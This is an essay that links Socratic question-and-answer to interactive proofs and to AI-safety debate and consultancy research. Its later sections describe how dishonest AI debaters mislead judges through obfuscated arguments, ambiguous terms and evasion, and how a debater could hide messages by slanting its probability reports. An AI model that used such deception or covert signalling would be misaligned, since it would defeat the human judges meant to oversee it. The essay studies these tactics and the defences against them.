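The right to qualify an answer can also help an evasive answerer. Against contentious opponents, Aristotle advises answerers to care about how the argument looks as well as about the truth. He says that where opinion is divided, they can change the terms without anyone noticing, which makes their position impossible to refute. So if the stronger arguer is answering, he can use distinctions to evade fair questions. The questioner can limit this a little by demanding that he either object or agree, but only if the questioner has thought of enough cases to support the demand.

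Aristotle's remedy is practice. He recommends taking an argument, assuming its conclusion is false, and working out which premise would then have to be rejected. He also tells the answerer to attack his own thesis before defending it. Cleinias could not have done that, since he did not know what Euthydemus would ask and had no thesis until he answered. He also could not count on a considerate opponent. Aristotle advises his readers not to practise on just anyone, and warns that even practice partners cannot refrain from contentious argument.

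Untrained people do better when they ask the questions. Aristotle says that everyone, amateurs included, makes some rough trial of people who claim to know things, and that a questioner can expose a pretender without knowing the subject. The questioner needs only the general principles and consequences that anyone who knew the subject would have to know. Ctesippus did this when he asked each brother how many teeth the other had. They would not answer, but went on claiming to know every subject that he and Socrates named, until Euthydemus took over the questioning again.

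## Adeimantus' complaint: being misled one small step at a time

Aristotle wrote for people who had time to practise, whereas Adeimantus, Glaucon's brother, speaks up in Book 6 of Plato's *Republic* for people who have not practised. Socrates, who has been arguing that philosophers should rule, has just listed the qualities a philosopher needs, among them a good memory, quickness, justice and courage, and asked whether Adeimantus would entrust a city to anyone else. Adeimantus answers that nobody could contradict this, but that people who hear Socrates argue have a complaint (487b–d).

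Adeimantus says that Socrates' listeners think they go a little astray at every question because they are not used to question and answer. By the end, the small errors have added up to a large one, and they seem to contradict what they said at first. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts players whom experts finally shut in so that they cannot move. Socrates plays with words instead of counters, and his opponents end up with nothing to say, "yet the truth is not affected by that outcome".

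Adeimantus' complaint is harder to answer than those of Protagoras or Callicles because he doesn't accuse Socrates of cheating or of picking rules that suit him, and his complaint doesn't depend on any particular bad step. As Jowett puts it in his *Introduction and Analysis* of Book 6, the silenced player may be right all the time. In a note on the passage, Shorey compares it to Francis Bacon's later remark that a syllogism binds assent but not things.

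### A reply about philosophers

Adeimantus then applies the complaint to the argument about philosophers. A listener may be unable to answer Socrates at any single question but still see that most people who stay with philosophy past their youth become cranks, if not rascals, and that even the best of them are useless to their cities. Socrates asks whether people who say this are wrong. Adeimantus says he doesn't know, and Socrates says he thinks they are right.

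Adeimantus asks how philosophers can be fit to rule, and Socrates answers with a parable. A ship's master is bigger and stronger than anyone aboard, but he is a little deaf, sees badly and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learnt to steer. They say nobody can teach navigation and are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says otherwise. They drug the master, take over the ship, and praise as a navigator whoever helped them most. They call the true pilot, who studies the seasons, winds and stars, a useless star-gazer. Socrates concludes that if the best philosophers are useless, those who do not use them are to blame.

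The parable of the ship is a good answer to what the listeners had observed. They were right about the philosophers, but a man can be fit to rule and still be useless as long as nobody lets him. The parable doesn't answer their complaint about the method. When Socrates recalls the objection a little later, he repeats the part about useless and wicked philosophers and leaves out the small errors. The parable could itself mislead a listener, since it assumes that ruling is a skill like navigation, which few people have. Anyone who accepts that assumption has granted much of the conclusion without being asked to. Protagoras had denied it in his fable, where Zeus gives everyone a share of justice.

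Shorey thinks setting facts against arguments is fair against eristic but not against dialectic. He may be right, but listeners would need to know which one they were hearing. In Book 7, Socrates and Glaucon agree to require by law that future rulers study how to ask and answer questions (534d). That would remedy the rulers' inexperience, but everyone else would remain as inexperienced as Adeimantus' listeners.

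### The safe speaker and the man who said it

Xenophon, a soldier and writer who also knew Socrates, describes the same practice with admiration. In the *Memorabilia* (tr. Marchant, 1923) he says that when Socrates argued something out himself, he proceeded by steps that were generally accepted, because he thought this the only sure method. Xenophon adds that Socrates won more agreement from his listeners than anyone else he had known (4.6.15). He reports Socrates as saying that Homer called Odysseus a "safe speaker" because Odysseus led people from one accepted truth to another. Odysseus is an odd model, since Hippias used him as his example of a false man.

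Xenophon and Adeimantus could be describing the same conversation, since Xenophon reports how many people agreed and Adeimantus reports what they thought afterwards. A "sure" method might reliably win agreement or reliably reach the truth, and Xenophon's evidence is only about agreement.

His example does show that agreed steps can do some good. Two people dispute which of two men is the better citizen, and Socrates takes them back to what a good citizen does. They agree that a good citizen makes the city richer in finance, makes it stronger than its rivals in war, turns enemies into friends on an embassy, and ends strife in debate, which gives them a basis for comparing the two men. But the Socrates who criticised Pericles' harbours and walls in the *Gorgias* would presumably have wanted to qualify the first two steps, which are easy to get agreement on because everyone already accepts them.

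In the *Alcibiades 1* (tr. Lamb, 1927), Socrates argues that in any exchange of question and answer, the answerer is the one who asserts whatever follows. Not all scholars still accept the dialogue as Plato's, according to *Socrates in Plato's Alcibiades*, though Nicholas Denyer defended its authenticity in 2001. The young Alcibiades is about to advise the Assembly, but under questioning he can hardly claim to know what is just. He says that "by what you say" it is not likely that he knows. Socrates calls this unfair, because Alcibiades said it himself (112e–113b). To show why, he asks whether one or two is the greater number, and by how much. Alcibiades answers that two is greater by one, so he, not Socrates, has said that two is one more than one.

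When Socrates asked about the numbers, Alcibiades supplied the answer himself. In the argument about justice, Socrates had put most of the content into the questions, and Alcibiades had replied with things like "That is true" and "Apparently not". The meaning of "saying" has changed from giving an answer to agreeing with one. Alcibiades is committed to what he agreed to, but he did not compose it. A fourth-century Athenian witness was in the same position when he swore to a statement that the litigant had drafted.

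Socrates adds that Alcibiades will be best persuaded if he hears himself state the conclusion (114e). That is probably true of many people, and it makes the choice of words matter more, because people have less reason to be suspicious of a conclusion they think is their own. Alcibiades agrees to answer because he doesn't think answering will harm him.

### How small doubts add up

Adeimantus gives no example of a small error, and his complaint could describe two quite different things. One is an accumulation of doubt.

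People who say yes to a question are rarely certain. Suppose an answerer grants *n* steps and believes each to degree 1 − *e*, where *e* is a small doubt. The chance that at least one step is false cannot be greater than the sum of the separate doubts, *ne*. So he can be sure only that his confidence in all the steps together should be at least 1 − *ne*, or zero if that number is negative. If the steps are independent, meaning that the truth of some tells him nothing about the others, his confidence in all of them should be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a doubt of 0.05 at each step, the figures are:

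| Steps granted | Guaranteed minimum | If the steps are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |

The minimum can be zero, as in a lottery where one of twenty tickets must win. You can be 95 per cent confident that any given ticket will lose, but you know that they won't all lose. At the other extreme, if the steps are either all true or all false, he can stay 95 per cent confident that they are all true, however many there are.

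A conclusion can be true even if one of the steps leading to it is false, so an answerer who has granted twenty independent steps should not decide that the conclusion is 64 per cent likely to be wrong. But the figures do limit how far a refutation can force him to move. If the steps together contradict his thesis, his confidence in the thesis and his confidence that all the steps are true cannot add up to more than 1. If he believes each step to degree 0.95, he can keep at most 0.15 for the thesis after three steps and at most 0.50 after ten. After twenty, he can still believe the thesis to degree 0.9, unless he has some further reason to think the steps are independent or connected. He then has to accept that at least one step is probably false, but he need not know which.

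According to *Socratic philosophizing*, Vlastos took Socrates to claim that a single argument proved the answerer's thesis false. A short argument can come close to doing this. The son in the *Dissoi Logoi* had to make only one admission, and he had little doubt about it. But in an argument with twenty steps, the answerer would need 0.9975 confidence in each step to guarantee 0.95 confidence that all of them are true, and few people are that sure of anything they say about virtue.

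Short answers can hide doubt, because a yes from someone who is nearly sure sounds the same as a yes from someone who is certain, and the questioner builds on both in the same way. An answerer could say "very probably" each time, but Euthydemus would have told him to leave out the qualification.

### How a word changes its meaning

Adeimantus' listeners say that they go a little astray at *every* question. This fits better with a gradual change in what the words mean than with accumulated doubt, which requires only one false step somewhere. If the meanings change, the answerer may be right about each step as he understands it, and even entirely certain, but the conclusion still doesn't follow.

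Socrates describes this kind of deception in Plato's *Phaedrus*. He says that arguing both sides of a question is a single art, which people use in private conversation as well as in courts and assemblies. Whoever has it can make things look alike and can expose the false likenesses that others have made (261d–e). Deception is easier between things that differ little, he says, so a speaker who moves from a thing to its opposite by small steps is more likely to escape notice. Reason's *Slippery Slope Arguments in History* (2022) includes the passage as an early example. Moore's *Deception and Knowledge in the Phaedrus* (2013) illustrates it with the time of day. At noon it is easier to convince someone that it is one o'clock than that it is midnight, but twelve one-hour steps would also reach midnight.

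Socrates wants to show that even a deceiver must know the truth. His argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows (261e–262b):

1. Deception happens more easily between things that differ little.
2. A speaker who moves by small steps is more likely to escape notice.
3. So anyone who means to deceive others, and not be deceived himself, must know exactly how things are alike and unlike.
4. Nobody who is ignorant of the truth about a thing can judge how far other things are like it.
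5. People who are deceived go wrong through certain resemblances.
6. So only someone who knows what each thing really is can lead others to the opposite by small steps, or avoid this himself.

Phaedrus agrees every time. Moore argues that he should have stopped at the third step. Phaedrus began by saying that orators need to know only what will seem true to their audience. He can accept the first two steps without giving this up, because he takes a small step to be one that the audience will accept. In the third step the likenesses become real ones. In Greek the change depends on two words, roughly "of the things that are", in the middle of a clause full of more striking words. But a deceiver needs to know which things his hearers confuse, and he can find that out by asking them.

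One can check this by keeping to one meaning of "alike" throughout. If it means "alike in the audience's eyes", the fourth step is false, because a speaker can know what people think without knowing whether they are right. If it means "really alike", the third step is false, because a deceiver can use a likeness that his hearers only imagine. Since no single meaning makes all the steps true, better evidence for each step would not help here, though it would if the problem were small doubts adding up.

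Moore thinks Socrates misleads Phaedrus on purpose, to show him how easily a tight argument deceives him. Socrates gives some warning by calling up the "arguments" as if they were living creatures, telling them to persuade Phaedrus, and letting them ask the questions. But he never tells Phaedrus afterwards what happened. A defender of the argument could say that an expert who wants to succeed every time had better know the subject. Moore agrees that knowledge is useful to a speaker, but the third step is the claim that it is necessary.

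### What a weaker listener can do

In Plato's *Laws* (tr. Bury, 1926), the stronger speaker offers a remedy himself. An unnamed Athenian wants to prove to two other old men, Clinias from Crete and Megillus from Sparta, that soul is older than body. He asks them to imagine that the three of them had to cross a river in flood (892d–893a). As the youngest and the most used to currents, he would try it first and leave them safe on the bank. He says the argument ahead might make them dizzy with questions they are not used to answering, so he will ask and answer the questions himself while they listen.

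This spares Clinias and Megillus the fate of the draughts players, because they have granted nothing that anyone could hold them to. The Athenian also tells them beforehand what he means to prove, whereas Aristotle's questioner hides it. But if they cannot follow the argument, they can't tell whether it succeeds, as people on a river bank can tell whether a man has got across. He has also excused them from objecting where the argument is hardest. The result is a long speech made of short questions, as it was when Socrates answered himself in the *Gorgias*.

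Clinias had just made a more useful point, that arguments set down in the laws stay there for people to examine for all time, so even a slow learner can come back to them often. A written list of steps would have settled what Protagoras had granted about the courageous and the confident. Socrates' complaint that books cannot answer questions matters less if the person who made the argument is still in the room. However, people who have the steps in front of them may still not check them. Moore believes he is the first to show that the argument in the *Phaedrus* is invalid, although readers had had it in writing for more than two thousand years. Perhaps they all missed the mistake, or perhaps some had a better reading than his.

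Someone who wants to check can do Aristotle's exercise and ask which step he would give up if the conclusion were false. This works well for accumulated doubt, because it turns up the step he was least sure of. If a word has changed meaning, every step may still look true to him. He can then check whether each word that occurs in more than one step means the same thing each time.

All this takes time. In a passage from Book 7 of the *Republic*, translated in *Definition of Dialektikè* (Suzanne 2026), Glaucon says he finds what Socrates has told him hard to accept but also hard not to accept, and that they will have to return to it many times (532d). A pause takes away the questioner's advantage of speed, but the answerer still has to find the mistake, and if he spends the pause away from the argument, he may drift back to what he thought before.

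Adeimantus' listeners used the easiest remedy, which is to ignore the steps and judge the conclusion afresh. This takes no skill in argument and can catch both kinds of error, though it doesn't reveal where the error is. How well it works depends on the listener's evidence. These listeners had watched actual philosophers, so their evidence was independent of Socrates, and it was good enough that he had to explain it. A listener who knows only that the conclusion feels wrong may just be relying on the belief that the argument was meant to test. Moore mentions an even simpler defence, which is not to listen, or not to agree to anything. It is completely effective, as he says, but it blocks good arguments as well as bad ones.

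### Reasonable doubt and stubbornness

After Alcibiades admits that he doesn't know what is just, he says that the Athenians seldom discuss justice anyway and mostly ask what is expedient. He sees that Socrates might ask again who taught him this. Socrates accuses him of treating the earlier proof like a worn-out coat and demanding a clean one (113e–114a). The accusation is fair, because Alcibiades has found no fault in the first argument and gives no sign of having learnt about expediency from anyone. He just doesn't want to go through the argument again. Shorey quotes a proverbial Greek line for this attitude from a comedy by Aristophanes: you will not persuade me even if you persuade me.

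A person who grants the steps and rejects the conclusion has to admit that something is wrong, either with a step or with the way the steps fit together, but he doesn't always have to say what. If there were only three steps, all nearly certain, and the words kept their meanings, he should be able to name the step he now gives up. If he can't, he is probably being stubborn. After twenty steps that a much better arguer chose and worded, "I must have gone wrong somewhere" is a reasonable reply. But he can't then keep using all twenty, and the reply is weaker if he has had the steps in writing and plenty of time, and still finds nothing wrong with them.

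Adeimantus handled his doubt better than Callicles, who also stayed unpersuaded but never asked to go back over the steps. Adeimantus admitted that nobody could answer Socrates, named the observation that kept him from agreeing, said he did not know who was right, and asked what Socrates thought.

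## Interactive proofs: questions that a stronger arguer cannot evade

The listeners Adeimantus described had to answer questions from a better arguer. In the 1980s, computer scientists studied the opposite arrangement, in which the weaker party asks the questions and the stronger party, who may be lying, answers them. They proved that for some claims a weak questioner can be almost certain of the truth, however clever the answerer is.

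*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) distinguishes proofs that can be written down in a book from proofs that can be explained in class. A lecturer has to answer only the questions that listeners ask, while the author of a book has to answer every possible question in advance. The paper turns this distinction, which resembles a complaint Socrates made about books, into a mathematical definition.

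Their answerer, the *prover*, has unlimited computing power. Their questioner, the *verifier*, can toss coins, but the time he may spend computing can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. An *interactive proof* is a set of rules for their conversation that meets two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an answerer who follows the rules will almost certainly convince the questioner.
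- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no answerer has more than a tiny chance of convincing the questioner, whatever he does.

Soundness assumes nothing about the answerer's honesty. The questioner needs to trust only that his own coin tosses are random.

### Telling two networks apart

In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave an example that needs almost no mathematics. A network (mathematicians call it a graph) is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them. Two networks count as the same if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. An answerer can easily show that two networks are the same by producing the renumbering, which the questioner then checks line by line. Showing that they are different is harder, because every renumbering has to fail, and a network of 20 points has more than two billion billion of them.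 At the time, nobody knew a general way to write a short proof that two networks differ.

A questioner can find out by asking questions:

1. He secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. He renumbers its points at random and shows the result to the answerer.
3. He asks whether it came from the first network or the second.
4. If the answer is wrong, he rejects the claim. If it is right, he starts again with a new toss.

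If the networks are different, the renumbered copy matches only one of them, and an answerer with unlimited power can always tell which. If they are the same, a renumbered copy of the first looks exactly like a renumbered copy of the second, so the answerer can only guess. His chance of answering every round correctly is one in two after one round, one in four after two, and one in 1,048,576 after 20.

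The questioner here repeats a single test that a lying answerer can pass only by luck, so each question halves the liar's chances of going undetected. In a long Socratic argument, by contrast, each further step can add to the doubt.

### What protects the questioner

In this test the coin tosses must be secret, since an answerer who saw them would pass every time. More generally, the questions must be unpredictable. Goldreich and colleagues point out that a questioner who tosses no coins can check only what he could have checked from a written proof, because an answerer with unlimited power could work out all the questions beforehand and write down the whole conversation. Gorgias, who said that nobody had asked him anything new for years, had a similar advantage. Secrecy matters less than unpredictability. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive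 Proof Systems*, report a theorem that a questioner can check just as many kinds of claim with coins the answerer can see, though he may have to ask different questions.

The answerer can say only "first" or "second", so he cannot avoid the question by making a speech. Euthydemus also demanded bare answers, but he used words with two meanings, so Cleinias needed to add a qualification. In the interactive proof, the claim is exact, so an honest answerer doesn't need to say more.

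The questioner can also check every answer without the other side's assent, because he knows which network he picked. Ctesippus wanted the same kind of check when he asked each of the two brothers how many teeth the other had. Socrates had no such check on what Polus said about shame, so he relied on Polus' assent.

Taking turns matters less. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example about remainders in division, the questioner sends all his questions at once and receives all the answers together.

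The questioner ends up with good grounds for believing that the networks differ, but he doesn't learn how they differ. A dishonest questioner could learn more than he should by slipping in a third network, because the answer might tell him which of the two it matched. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar abuse in their example about remainders. They and Goldreich's team devised *zero-knowledge* proofs, from which even a cheating questioner learns essentially nothing except that the claim is true.

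Adi Shamir completed the proof of the theorem IP = PSPACE in December 1989, according to *Lecture Notes 22*. The theorem means that a questioner of this kind can check the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer took. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, call it surprising that a questioner with limited time and some coins to toss can settle as much as a game against a clever opponent can. But the theorem covers only questions with exact meanings, and nobody has found a way to put "Is doing wrong worse than suffering it?" in that form.

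### Two arguers and a judge

People who use AI systems may have to judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge names as the winner the one that said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

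Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are counting prime numbers in front of a judge. Alice says that there are 78,500 primes below a million, which is two too many. She must also say how many of them are below 500,000 and how many are above. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge has to do only some simple arithmetic and test whether that number is prime. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

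The judge asks no questions in this game and relies on Bob to find the wrong half, so Bob has to be about as capable as Alice. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger, she may tell lies Bob can't refute, and they suggest using two copies of the same system. They also say the theorem is only an analogy for debates in ordinary language. A human judge may already believe Alice's false statement, and Bob might not be able to change the judge's mind.

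"AI Safety via Debate" describes a simple test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognized 59.4 per cent of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a wrong digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. Without that requirement, the honest debater won 74.4 per cent of the time.

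### Questioning a copy

Vagueness also helped dishonest debaters when people argued with each other. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics problems and one side had to defend a wrong answer. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or asked their own to change the subject. The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim, but the dishonest side could still exploit ambiguous words.

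Suppose a debater says that there are five primes up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If his opponent attacks the first claim, he lists 2, 3 and 5. If she attacks the second, he lists 5 and 7. He has counted 5 twice, but he can defend each claim on its own. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble in it, a debater similarly used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice and the air. The opponent often could not explain the trick clearly within the 250-character limit.

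The researchers' solution was *cross-examination*. The opponent can question a copy of the debater as he was when he made the statement, before he knew which part she would attack. She can question several copies, which cannot consult one another. If they all say that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second claim is false, and she attacks that. If they all say that both ranges include 5, she can object that the two counts don't add up to a total. If the copies disagree, she shows the judge their answers. If Cleinias could have questioned copies of Euthydemus about what "learn" meant, the brothers would have found it much harder to switch meanings.

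In theory, cross-examination also lets a judge settle some questions that are beyond ordinary debate because their full answers involve too much detail for him to read. The human debaters couldn't be copied as easily as software, so they had to act in good faith, and if one seemed to have changed his meaning to suit the argument, they went back and replayed the debate from that point.

### Arguments with a hidden fault

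Even when every word is clear, a debater may know that an argument is wrong and be unable to find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knew its factors when they wrote. A dishonest debater claiming that it is prime picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if she could always tell which, she could keep narrowing the range until she found a factor.

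Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would be a problem in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments like it. But they found they could construct less obvious ones for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He then supports that subclaim with others chosen the same way. After many rounds, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support his answer, and he doesn't need to know which ones are false.

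The honest debater is then in the same position as Adeimantus' listeners. The judge cannot side with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments less than halfway, and each already had about 30 claims. On the claims they had broken down furthest, the widest gap between the two sides' estimates was about 100 per cent against 96. To decide for the honest side, a judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

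The 2018 theorem avoided this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, so that Bob could always find the wrong half. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side with realistic computing power can win against a liar with far more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and a hard question may require far too many steps.

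### Answering with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the answerer may say. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely they are to be true, separately and together, instead of accepting or rejecting them. Alice chooses one subclaim, says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. She gains points if she is right about the direction and loses them if she is wrong, and the number depends on how far off Bob was. In the early rounds, Bob's error is the gap between his figure for a claim and what his figures for its subclaims imply. In the last round, it is the gap between his figure and a human's judgement of one small question.

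Suppose Alice offers 20 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each is 95 per cent likely to be true but that they cannot all be true. Alice then has to pick a figure that is badly wrong. She will most likely pick a true subclaim, where Bob's figure is off by only five percentage points, so she gains very little. Bob therefore wins under these rules if neither of them can find the mistake. If he could answer only yes or no, he might have granted all 20 subclaims.

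Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average score low without using vastly more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, assuming she can answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable to degree *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance.

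One example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. Even if someone picked the flawed ones in the most damaging way, *ρ* would be only 4, however many studies there were. But for a chain of 20 steps that all have to be true, *ρ* is 20, because doubts of one in 20 about each step can add up to certain failure. *ρ* rises with every step added to the chain.

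The organizers of a debate have to choose *ρ* in advance. If they set it low, an honest prover may lose with a correct argument that depends on every step. If they set it high, she can win, but perhaps by very little. With three levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees her an average score of 1/256 when *ρ* is 4, but only 1/160,000 when it is 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their rules will reject some correct arguments, because these can't be told apart from false ones of the same kind. They suggest that a computer program could check mathematical steps instead.

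The guarantees have other limits:

- They hold on average, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.
- The limit they prove on Bob's computing costs grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so Alice could really offer only a few at a time, not 20.
- They show that a good enough Bob exists, but the method they use to construct him needs the right answers to begin with. Developers would have to hope that training produced him.

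The theorem also protects a judge who has Bob's help. It does nothing for a person who has to answer Alice alone.

The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability in terms of the wrong kind of probability. Experts had missed the faulty step, even in a written proof, before three of the six authors found and fixed it.

### When the judge is wrong, and when he is right

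All these forms of debate rely on the judge to get the last small question right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work from the same year showing that dishonest debaters could win if judges made systematic errors. A varied jury might reduce that risk.

A debater can also mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a correct answer often has several true arguments for it. A debater with another aim can choose which one to use, how to frame it and what to mention first. Socrates had similar freedom when he asked Protagoras about the parts of virtue and ignored Protagoras's argument about punishment.

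Holland and colleagues study hidden messages in the debates that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed in 2023. One debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the rules allow small errors because the judge can only estimate the true figures. The debater can therefore make each report slightly too high or too low, depending on the message he wants to send about an unrelated matter. No single error is large enough for him to lose, but over many rounds the message can become clear. Holland and colleagues propose having the opponent compare reports from several rounds and look for errors that consistently run in one direction. This leaves the debater less room to slant his reports, but it makes more work for the judge and does not stop every hidden message.

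## Questioning a single AI adviser: the consultancy experiments

People who ask an AI system for advice usually have no second system to point out its mistakes, but they can ask it more questions. Since 2023, several research teams have tested how much this helps. In an experiment called a *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer the experimenters have assigned. A judge who knows less about the subject questions the adviser and then decides whether the answer is right. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

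The judge, who is the weaker party, asks questions and the stronger AI adviser answers them, as when Socrates stopped Hippias at the word "wiliest". But unlike the questioner in an interactive proof, the judge has no secret coin toss to check the replies against.

### Why researchers compare it with debate

A judge's score in a consultancy depends partly on how hard the questions are, so researchers also put similar questions to judges in a debate, where a second adviser argues for the other answer. In both formats, each answer is equally likely to be right before anyone speaks. Researchers also tried to equalize how much the judges read, usually by letting a lone adviser write twice as much per turn as each debater. The main remaining difference is that in a debate, someone equally well informed can reply to the adviser.

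The adviser in consultancy is wrong half the time, which is worse than most real advisers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of a common way of training AI systems, in which people rate a system's answers and it learns to produce the kind they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the system may learn only to sound truthful.

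### Advisers who had read the story

Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. Advisers could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations, so judges knew the wording was accurate, but an adviser could still have chosen the passage to mislead them. Judges could continue for as many rounds as they liked, though each round slightly lowered their score. Most participants were students from New York University's debating team.

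Judges got 84 per cent of the debates right and 74 per cent of the consultancies. Human advisers who argued for a wrong answer deceived judges 40 per cent of the time. Consultancies averaged four rounds and debates 2.7, although the lone advisers quoted more of the story in each round. The scoring penalised confident mistakes and extra rounds, and the average consultancy judge would have scored better by giving each answer 50 per cent and stopping immediately. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the team devised consultancy several months after the debates began, when some of the participants had changed.

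When GPT-4 took the advisers' place, the gap disappeared, with judges right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can detect a badly told lie but can never be completely sure that an honest adviser is telling the truth.

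*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with a better persuader. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy.

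Even in consultancy, judges did much better than guessing. People who saw only the question and the two answers got 60 per cent right on a separate batch of questions. So a lone adviser who was wrong half the time still seems to have left the judges better informed, at least when they could rely on the quotations.

### Whether it matters who asks

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the judges' questions helped. In *static* debates, judges read a finished transcript. In *interactive* debates, they could comment and question either side after each round. Judges were equally accurate in both formats. This surprised the researchers, since judges who can ask questions can steer the debate toward whatever they are unsure about.

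In the static form of consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the adviser and the human judge only read the exchange. Khan and colleagues saw no significant difference here either. People apparently did about as well with a model's questions as with their own. Neither this experiment nor the one by Michael and colleagues gave human judges a lone adviser whom nobody questioned, so it remains unknown how people would have done without any questions.

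Some evidence suggests that questions help when the judge is an AI model. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies of up to six rounds with model judges. Accuracy rose with the number of rounds because advisers who were wrong became less persuasive, though advisers who were right did too. The researchers think that model judges agree too readily with a lone adviser, and that seeing it questioned makes them less deferential. People may be less deferential to begin with, and so have less to gain.

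### What the judge does not know to ask

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts. In 74 per cent of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the adviser to produce the decisive quotation. Only 14 per cent involved a judge believing an adviser with no plausible evidence. Michael and colleagues had found the same main fault, in 52 per cent of their consultancy errors.

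When judges asked for contrary evidence, the adviser typically quoted another passage that seemed to support its answer. The judge then could not tell whether the adviser was hiding contrary evidence or whether none existed. Asking whether anything in the story counts against the answer does not help, because the adviser will say no whether it is right or wrong. The judge needs a question that a correct adviser and an incorrect one would answer differently, and usually has to know something about the story to think of one.

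Weak questions raise a judge's confidence slowly. Suppose a judge starts out 50 per cent confident that the adviser is right, and each question has a one-in-five chance of exposing an adviser who is wrong and never trips up one who is right. One good answer raises the judge's confidence to 56 per cent. Five good answers raise it to 75 per cent, but only if each question is a separate test. If all five miss the same hidden passage, the judge learns hardly more from five answers than from one. In the test with two networks, five correct answers would have raised the judge's confidence from 50 to 97 per cent.

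Michael and colleagues found that careful questioning did sometimes draw out the right passage. They expect this to get harder when the evidence is much longer than a short story or when the adviser is better at hiding things.

In a debate, the judge doesn't have to know what one side has left out, because the opponent has also read the story and wants to win. But the opponent can still argue badly. In 67 per cent of the wrong verdicts on debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

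The quotations were an important safeguard. When Khan and colleagues took them away from model judges, accuracy fell in both debates and consultancies, because advisers with the wrong answer could make things up. When they kept the quotations and removed the arguments, accuracy was much higher than with both, so the advisers' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Human judges seem to have sensed this, since 81 per cent of those who filled in a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

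### What happens when the adviser argues better

Using model judges let Khan and colleagues compare many advisers of different skill. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers did. With the most persuasive advisers, model judges got 76 per cent of the debates right and 54 per cent of the consultancies, where guessing would get 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that the advisers had already learnt to argue well for true answers, so extra effort at persuasion mostly improved their case for false ones.

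Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model to persuade instead of only selecting its best arguments. Training it to win debates raised a model judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training it to persuade as a lone adviser produced no such gain. The judge asked no questions, so the lone-adviser result applies only to one-sided argument without questioning.

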